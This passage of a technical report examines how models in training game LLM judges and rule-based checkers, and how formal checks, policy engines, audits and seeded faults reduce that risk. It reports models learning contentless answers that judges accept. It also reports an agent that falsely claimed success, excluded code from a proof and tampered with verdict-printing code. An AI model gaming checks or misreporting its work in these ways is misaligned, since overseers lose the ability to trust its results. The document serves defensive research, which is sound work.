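A checker's error is also more dangerous if a model can exploit it on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate was the same in every version of the experiment. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share of the model's accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy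 at 84%, though the results varied widely between runs.

This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Approving an answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give that answer on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on every problem, no rejections counteract the approvals. Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors could lead to accuracies as much as 38 percentage points apart.

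### Adding a judge to an answer matcher

*From Accuracy to Robustness* trained the same model with and without a judge behind a rule-based matcher, so it is a fairly direct test of the argument.

The researchers first tested three common matchers on answers to maths problems. They compared the matchers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, which agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. When a matcher accepted an answer, it was right about 99% of the time or more. But the weakest matcher missed 14% of correct answers, and the one they later used in training missed about 7%. In a typical miss, the model answered 45° and the stored answer was π/4. The matchers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

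The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, on maths problems. In one run, only the matcher could approve an answer. In the others, every answer that the matcher rejected went to a judge, whose approval earned the same reward. Any wrong answer could therefore reach the judge in those runs, and the model made eight attempts at each problem.

The precision and recall in the table are for answers that the matcher rejected. The scores are averages over six maths tests, taken at the best point of each run. The model scored 41.0 before training.

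| Judge behind the matcher | Precision | Recall | Score after training | Did the model game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Small untrained judge | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | No |
| The same judge, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | Yes |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned judge | 90% | 86% | 57.0 | No |
| xVerify-3B, which outputs only a verdict | 90% | 78% | No average given | No |

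The untrained judge raised the score by 2.3 points, even though about a third of its acceptances in the accuracy test were wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. It improved on both measures but became a worse grader in training. From about step 450, its approvals rose sharply. GPT-4o marked the model's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and its marks fell steeply towards the end. The model had learned to give answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted. The score of 55.6 is the best of the run, so it does not reflect most of the damage.

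A matcher would reject such answers, so the gaming occurred in the cases the judge decided, as the argument predicts. But the researchers saw no gaming when only the matcher gave approval, so adding the judge created the opportunity for gaming rather than moving it from elsewhere.

The same thing happened with other training data. On a second set of maths problems, the model scored 58.7 with the matcher alone, 60.6 with general-verifier and 55.5 with the fine-tuned judge. On a test of science questions, the scores were 41.4, 45.0 and 35.9. The score with the fine-tuned judge was slightly below the 36.4 the model scored before training.

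With xVerify-3B as the judge, the training marks and GPT-4o's marks never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. On the one test the researchers report for this run, the AIME 2024 maths competition, the model scored 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the run with the untrained judge and 15.3% for the run with the matcher alone. They suggest that a judge that writes out its reasoning is easier to mislead while it does so. When they gave the judges deliberately worthless answers, the fine-tuned judge accepted 19%, the untrained one 12% and xVerify-3B 0.4%.

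That makes xVerify-3B look like the safest choice, but a short verdict alone may not be enough protection. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge with yes-or-no verdicts, and training against it collapsed in five of ten runs. The effect of fine-tuning is also a little uncertain, because the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the original question and the untrained judge's did not.

Gaming can also move to the part of a single task that the judge marks. *Gaia2* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that operate a simulated phone. Its grader requires exact matches for fields such as ID numbers and uses a model judge for free text such as messages. On 450 labelled runs, this combination had a precision of 99%, compared with 53% for a model judge alone. But a model in training gamed an early version of the grader through the text that the judge marked, so the developers added another check.

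### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to game

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for the fine-tuned judge's failure. They studied 14 "tricks", meaning kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept. A model under training can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then approves. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured both rates before training and multiplied them:

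rewards per step = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Their training used 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 4% of answers and works 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step. One that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers would earn less than one, so the model will probably learn the less reliable trick first.

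This product predicted the results well. Gaming took hold in 12 of the 36 main training runs with seven judges, and in all 12 the model first exploited the trick with the highest expected rewards. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that trick in only six of them. No trick with fewer than about 1.9 expected rewards per step took hold. Ranking the judges by their accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance at predicting which tricks the model would exploit.

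The judges included the fine-tuned one from *From Accuracy to Robustness* and the original model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 98% against 93%, but it accepted two of the tricks on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the model gamed the fine-tuned judge in all three runs, the original in one of three, and a smaller version of xVerify in none. The original was not gamed in the earlier study, but given these results, that is weak evidence that it is safe. The researchers in that study suspected that their model was not strong enough to exploit the judge's flaws.

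Gaming occurred only on hard problems, which the model could solve in just one or two of eight tries. As with HERO, training compares each answer with the other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

When the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each answer when it accepts six. A trick that fools the judge is therefore reinforced most on tasks where honest attempts usually fail. This is a problem for a pipeline that uses a judge for its hardest tasks, because people will also find the judge's mistakes hardest to spot on those tasks.

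Lyu and colleagues also did two runs with a rule that rejected the trick the model had previously used. The rule delayed the gaming by only 10 and 20 steps out of 300, and the model then used a different trick. The gaming did move in these runs, but from one of the judge's flaws to another.

These experiments exaggerate how readily gaming appears, because the researchers first taught the model the tricks. In the main runs, tricks made up about a quarter of the examples in a preparatory round of training. In six later runs they made up only 3% to 3.8%, and gaming still developed in all six. Before any preparation, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers used a trick, and no gaming appeared in the runs that skipped the preparatory round. A small model may therefore never find a flaw in its judge by chance. But the clinic's supplier can read about known flaws.

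A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can also go out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge working without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A judge may thus become less accurate as the model it grades improves during training, even if that model never learns to game the judge.

Still, a much better judge helps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge marked the answers against rubrics, lists of points a good answer should cover. On the medical rubrics, GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. At each stage of training, the researchers looked at the points that the judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o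 mini as the judge, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

### Models also game fixed rules

The better judge solved only part of the problem for Mahmoud and colleagues. Other judges, which compared answers without seeing the rubric, preferred the model's answers from before training on 78% of questions. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Because the weakness was in the rubrics, even a perfect judge would have rewarded the same answers.

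In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a fixed formula even did worse than a model judge. The researchers trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which facts about the request mattered to each decision. One of their training formulas rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant facts. The model's score under this formula reached 0.94, while its score based on the exact calculation fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.87.

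When Arunkumar and colleagues used a model judge in the marking, the results were about as good as with the exact score. But the judge only identified which facts an explanation cited, and the rest of the marking used the exact formula. The result is therefore better evidence for asking a judge small factual questions, as FormalJudge does, than for letting it decide whether an explanation is good.

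*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar failure in a logic checker. The task was to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether an answer gave the right labels. Models learned to give the right labels without finding a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

These cases narrow the displacement argument. A supplier can exploit a gap in the specification, or a bug outside the proved part of a program, just as well as it can exploit an easily fooled judge. The gap may be easier to exploit, because a fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, and that is the kind of mistake Egashira and colleagues' models learned to use. The prediction that gaming moves to the judge is therefore safe only where the checker's specification captures the whole requirement.

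Relying on rules alone also has a drawback, because in both maths and science the model scored lower with the matcher alone than with a judge that it did not game. Models also do not exploit every mistake they could. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs, but such programs did not become more common over 800 steps of training. A designer who removes the judge because of gaming that might never happen gives up the higher scores a judge can bring.

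### When the fallback region is the attack surface

For the clinic, the answer depends mostly on who submits the work and what the judge's approval is worth to them.

| Who submits the change | What happens to the judge's mistakes | The fallback region is |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who sends it in once and wants it to work | Nobody looks for them | Merely less accurate |
| A supplier who earns money for each acceptance and can resubmit freely | The supplier can find one and reuse it | The attack surface |
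| A model that training rewards for approval by the checker or the judge | Training reinforces any mistake that the model triggers often enough | The attack surface, especially on hard tasks |
| A model that training rewards only for the checker's approval | They earn nothing | Merely less accurate, though gaps in the specification remain open to gaming |

The clinic can plan with the judge's measured error rate if the judge is merely less accurate than the formal checker on the cases it decides. But that rate comes from work that nobody had shaped to get past the judge, so it is a poor guide if those cases are where gaming happens.

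A pipeline can also reward the judge's approval without training on it. Suppose the clinic trains 20 versions of its model on the checker's approval alone, then keeps the version whose changes the judge accepts most often. Each version then counts as one attempt at getting the judge's approval. The risk of gaming grows with the number of versions, but it is much smaller here than with training on the judge's verdicts, since 20 attempts are few compared with the 256 that Lyu and colleagues' model made at every step.

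The clinic cannot detect gaming from the pipeline's own records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training with a fixed grader that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. The outputs and verdicts could be identical to those from training in which every accepted answer is right, so a rising acceptance rate could mean that the model is improving or that it has found a flaw in the grader. In the maths experiments, the researchers could tell the difference only because GPT-4o marked the answers separately. The clinic will also need some evidence about accepted changes that does not come from the judge that accepted them.

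## Reducing the judge's share and auditing it

People can supply that independent evidence by auditing a sample of accepted changes, but their time is expensive. The clinic should therefore start by sending fewer cases to the judge.

### Making more work checkable

The easiest measure is to restrict the form of a submission. If an AI agent requests an appointment in free text, only a person or a model can tell what it is requesting. If it has to fill in fields for the doctor, start time and end time, a few lines of code can check the request. Similarly, a matcher rejected an answer because the model wrote 45° instead of π/4, and an instruction to give angles in radians would have prevented this.

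Simple rules of this kind can enforce many safety requirements. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the written safety requirements for AI agents in three benchmarks. They found that code could enforce 74% of them, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a passenger has already flown part of a trip that the agent is about to cancel. But 85% of the 80 safety benchmarks they reviewed had no requirements precise enough to verify. For many pipelines, the first step is therefore to write precise requirements.

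*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reproduces Hong and colleagues' results for an agent that handles medical records. The agent broke a rule in 39% of runs when it had general-purpose access to the records system, and in 23% when it had a separate tool for each kind of request, each with fixed fields. Adding checks for the 23 rules that the researchers had coded reduced the figure to zero. This result was guaranteed because the study counted only violations of those rules.

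Some properties that a proof does not cover can still be checked with a pass-or-fail test. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified cryptographic software. Such software should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because differences in timing can reveal the key. The proofs did not cover timing, so Philipp also required the code to pass timing tests. Where a check was weak, however, the agents looked for ways around it. When one agent could not prove some steps, it marked them as assumptions and reported success. After its instructions forbade this, it excluded code from the proof instead.

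### Requiring a proof with the submission

The clinic could also require the submitter to prove that a change is safe. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) traces this idea to George Necula's "proof-carrying code" of 1997 and extends it to AI agents, which would attach a certificate to each action they propose. The submitter has to find the proof, which can be very hard. The receiver only has to trust a small checker, which can usually verify the proof quickly.

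Linux is a good test case because it lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system. A faulty one could compromise the whole machine, so Linux analyses each program first and rejects it unless the analysis rules out errors such as stray writes. Like other abstract interpreters, this analyser rejects some safe programs. For example, one program writes n bytes to an 800-byte array, where n is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − n more bytes after them. The second write cannot go past byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the analyser tracks n and 800 − n as separate numbers, each between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

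Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a change to Linux that lets the submitter fill this gap with a proof:

1. Linux writes a formula that describes the failure. Here, n is between 0 and 800 and the second write ends after byte 800.
2. A constraint solver on the submitter's side looks for a proof that no value of n satisfies the formula. For this program, the proof has 33 steps.
3. A checker inside Linux goes through the proof. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of 50 fixed rules, and the last step must be a contradiction.
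4. If the proof passes, the analysis continues. Otherwise, Linux rejects the program.

Because Linux generates the formula, the submitter cannot prove an easier statement instead. In Sun's tests, the method accepted 403 of 512 programs that Linux had previously rejected. Linux has to trust the checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, but not the solver, which has more than 500,000.

Even 5,000 lines can hide serious bugs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 in this checker when they tried to describe it formally. Some let false steps through and others caused memory errors. The researchers showed that forged proofs could make Linux accept unsafe programs. They therefore built Keel, a replacement with machine-checked proofs of three properties:

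- It accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution.
- It makes no memory errors, even when Linux refuses its requests for memory.
- Its running time and memory use grow no faster than in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can tie up the machine with a small proof that takes hours to check.

Keel rejected the forged proofs without turning away any real program that the old checker had accepted. Of 1,588 program files, both versions of Linux loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast overall. But proving that its roughly 6,600 lines of C match their specification took 52,398 lines of proof. AI tools helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. The trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of Linux that writes the formula.

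This arrangement needs no judge, since a program without a valid proof doesn't run. It works only where the receiver can write the formula, as the clinic can for double-booking but not for "pleasant to use". AI is also making it easier to demand proofs by reducing the human work needed to produce them. Philipp reports that one cryptographic module, with a proof that it had no run-time errors, took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. That is a single comparison, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

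### Moving the judge to design time

Someone still has to interpret rules written in prose, but a model can do that once, when the clinic writes its policy, instead of before every action. People can then correct its interpretation before anyone relies on it. Submitters also cannot get an exception to a fixed rule by arguing for one.

Mondl and colleagues built a pipeline that works this way:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists the possible actions and the data each one uses.
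2. A model reads the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules.
3. Cedar's parser and analysis tools reject drafts that contain errors, contradictions or rules with no effect.
4. A second model compares the draft with the original text, and its criticisms go back to the first model for another attempt.
5. Once a draft passes, an engine that contains no AI model applies the rules to every action. If the engine fails, it blocks the action.

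Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules on recorded runs from the medical benchmark, for which Hong and colleagues had written a policy of 88 rules. The Cedar rules covered more of the policy than the 23 rules that Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. But they also blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even on ordinary tasks. A rule that banned all changes would have done as well on this measure. Mondl and colleagues did not test how many tasks an agent could still finish. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change, and an agent that knew this might comply.

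Mondl and colleagues warn that developers will switch off protections that block too much. A trial run can reveal overblocking early. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a commercial service that also turns plain-English rules into Cedar. Customers can log the service's decisions before enforcing them. The clinic could use this log to count how many legitimate bookings a new policy would have blocked.

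Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it is poorly suited to rules about the order of events, such as "look up a booking before cancelling it". LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe in *LEANGUARD*, can handle such rules. It checks every action against a policy written in Lean, using the system's own database and a record of earlier events. An agent cannot satisfy a rule just by claiming that the customer has agreed, and missing data counts as a refusal. Sankar and colleagues also proved that the program applies each rule exactly as its formal definition requires.

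Five small and mid-sized models ran as agents on customer-service tasks, with and without LeanGuard. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbade without it, and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused an action. When it also explained which rule the action would break, the share was 70.9%, which was not statistically significantly different from that of unguarded agents.

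A second test measured resistance to attacks. The success rate of direct attempts to hijack the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The policy in this test let agents read data but not change it, so any task that needed a change failed. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely needed changes, agents did as well as before and most attacks still failed. The overall result therefore reflects this strict policy as much as it reflects LeanGuard.

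Both systems leave some work to models. In the Cedar pipeline, models write the rules and judge whether they match the policy. For LeanGuard, a model drafts the rules and people correct them. In the customer-service tests, a model also decided whether the customer had given consent, and was sometimes wrong. Neither system can block harm done through the agent's messages to customers. Attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41% without it.

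A formal rule can also depend on a judge. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes rules that depend on screening for harmful content or sensitive information. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information. The pipeline should record such a decision as the judge's, even though a formal rule acts on it.

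### Choosing a default for "unknown"

When a checker reaches no verdict, the pipeline can refuse the change, hold it for a person or let the judge decide. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

The first worked example had 70 unsettled programs, of which 30 were good and 40 were bad. The judge accepted 27 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones. We assume that a human review costs $30 and is always right. The other costs in the table are also invented.

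| Kind of change | Cost of accepting a bad one | Cost of refusing a good one | Refuse all 70 | Review all 70 | Let the judge decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a button | $20 | $50 | $1,500 | $2,100 | **$330** |
| Optional feature that edits patient records | $10,000 | $50 | **$1,500** | $2,100 | $90,150 |
| Urgent repair to the booking code | $10,000 | $500 | $15,000 | **$2,100** | $91,500 |

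For the button, the judge's total is $330, which is 9 × $20 for the bad changes it accepts plus 3 × $50 for the good ones it refuses. Even if a supplier learned to get all 40 bad changes past the judge, the total would be $950 and the judge would still be the cheapest choice. For changes to patient records, the judge is far too expensive even at its normal error rate.

Explaining a refusal can make it less disruptive. When refusals came with explanations, Sankar and colleagues' agents made fewer blocked attempts (719 instead of 983) and more often went on to complete the action properly. Explaining a sound checker's refusal is safe because the submitter can get past the checker only by meeting the rule. Explaining a judge's refusal is riskier, since the submitter may also learn how to get a bad change accepted.

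### Auditing each route separately

The pipeline should record whether the checker or the judge decided each case. Suppose the clinic accepts 1,000 changes in a month, 900 on the checker's verdict and 100 on the judge's, and the only bad ones are 20 that the judge accepted. The overall error rate is only 2%, although a fifth of the judge's acceptances are wrong. A random sample of 100 from all 1,000 changes would include only about ten that the judge accepted.

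The clinic should therefore draw a random sample from each route. If it also wants an overall error rate, it can weight each route's result by the number of cases in that route. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) used this method on answers grouped by the model's confidence. The estimates were sound even though the models were often overconfident, because the method relies only on random sampling within each group.

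To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the judge's acceptances are wrong, auditors need to check about 300 and find no errors, by the same calculation as for EVIDENT's lost bugs. If they find one error, they need to check about 470 in total. They should plan for this, because even a judge that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without an error. At 100 acceptances a month, the clinic would have to audit every one for three months. With so few cases, a person may as well decide them instead of the judge. Auditors can take a smaller sample from the checker's route, mainly to look for gaps in the specification.

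If the clinic used a second model as the auditor to save money, people would still need to measure that model's own errors, which can take more work than the second model saves. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a second model that checked its answers. Even under ideal assumptions, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than a direct audit. In one pairing, the second model judged 84% of answers correctly, but the method needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

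A model can help more by suggesting which cases people should audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends people more of the cases where the models' outputs poorly predict a person's answer. The method corrects for the uneven sampling, which works only if every case has some chance of an audit. The clinic could then check the results as often as it liked without weakening the guarantee. In one test, the method needed about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

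### Seeding faults and watching the rates

Random audits may never find a rare kind of fault, so the clinic should also submit known bad changes and see whether the pipeline stops them. Philipp (2026) did this in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* with a system in which AI agents write and verify proof checkers. Of 61 planted faults, 44 targeted the proof checker or the program that validates translations into logic, and none of those got through. The other 17 targeted the surrounding tools, such as the one that stops agents from editing an approved specification, and 14 got through.

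After repairs, the tools stopped all 17 faults. But Philipp had designed the repairs with these in mind, so new faults might still succeed. In an earlier trial, an agent trying to deceive the system changed the code that prints verdicts, then reported that it had created nothing. In this system, an agent's own evidence about its work does not count, and a separate agent repeats every check from a clean copy.

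Between audits, two figures can give early warning. One is the share of cases that the checker leaves unsettled. If it rises, the work may have changed, or a submitter may have found that complicated code avoids the checker. The other is the judge's acceptance rate, which depends on both the work and the judge:

acceptance rate = share of good work × chance of accepting good work + share of bad work × chance of accepting bad work

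For the 70 unsettled programs, the judge's overall acceptance rate is 43% × 90% + 57% × 22.5% = 51%. Suppose it rises to 65%. If the judge hasn't changed, the share of good programs has grown from 43% to 63%. But if the work is no better, the judge now accepts 46% of bad programs, up from 22.5%. Only an audit can show which has happened. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent's measured pass rate jumped from 23.1% to 80.0% after a change that suited the judge's phrasing but had no content.

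### Why an early audit goes out of date

An audit done before training or deployment can miss the flaws that a submitter later exploits. At first, Lyu and colleagues' model used tricks so rarely that an audit of 300 answers would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one.

Lyu and colleagues' own method, which looks for specific tricks, is much better at predicting which trick a model will exploit first. It is less useful for predicting later ones. In three of four runs, a second trick had replaced the first by the end of training, even though it had scored lower beforehand than any trick that took hold in the main experiments.

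The judge's test cases can mislead in the same way. The developers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed with them on 51.9% of the full set.

Gao and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases and their correct labels follow a fixed pattern, which training changes. The clinic should therefore start a new count whenever it changes the model, the judge or the policy, and audit fresh samples at regular intervals during training.

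### A checklist for outside reviewers

A reviewer with little time should start with the fourth and fifth questions, because the answers show how much the pipeline depends on the judge and whether anyone has measured its errors.

| Question | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does each checker's verdict guarantee? | The specification, a plain-English version and the trusted base | The product is "verified", but nobody can say what the proof covers |
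| 2. Who controls the specification? | The approval record and a list of people and systems that can edit it | The AI system under review can change it |
| 3. What happens when a checker fails? | A demonstration in which someone stops the checker halfway | The pipeline reports a pass |
| 4. How many acceptances come from the judge? | Monthly counts for each route | One overall accuracy figure |
| 5. How often is the judge wrong when it accepts? | A random human audit of its acceptances | A claim of "under 1%" based on 50 cases |
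| 6. What does a submitter gain from the judge's approval? | The payment or reward rules and the limit on retries | Unlimited retries, or training on the judge's verdicts |
| 7. Which planted faults got through? | The full list, including faults from outsiders | Only faults that the developers had already fixed |
| 8. How much good work does the pipeline block? | Completion rates for ordinary tasks | Only the number of blocked actions |
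| 9. Is the audit up to date? | Dates of the audit and of the latest changes to the model, judge and policy | An audit from before training |
| 10. Can an outsider reproduce the verdicts? | A sample of cases to rerun from a clean copy | The AI system's own reports are the only evidence |
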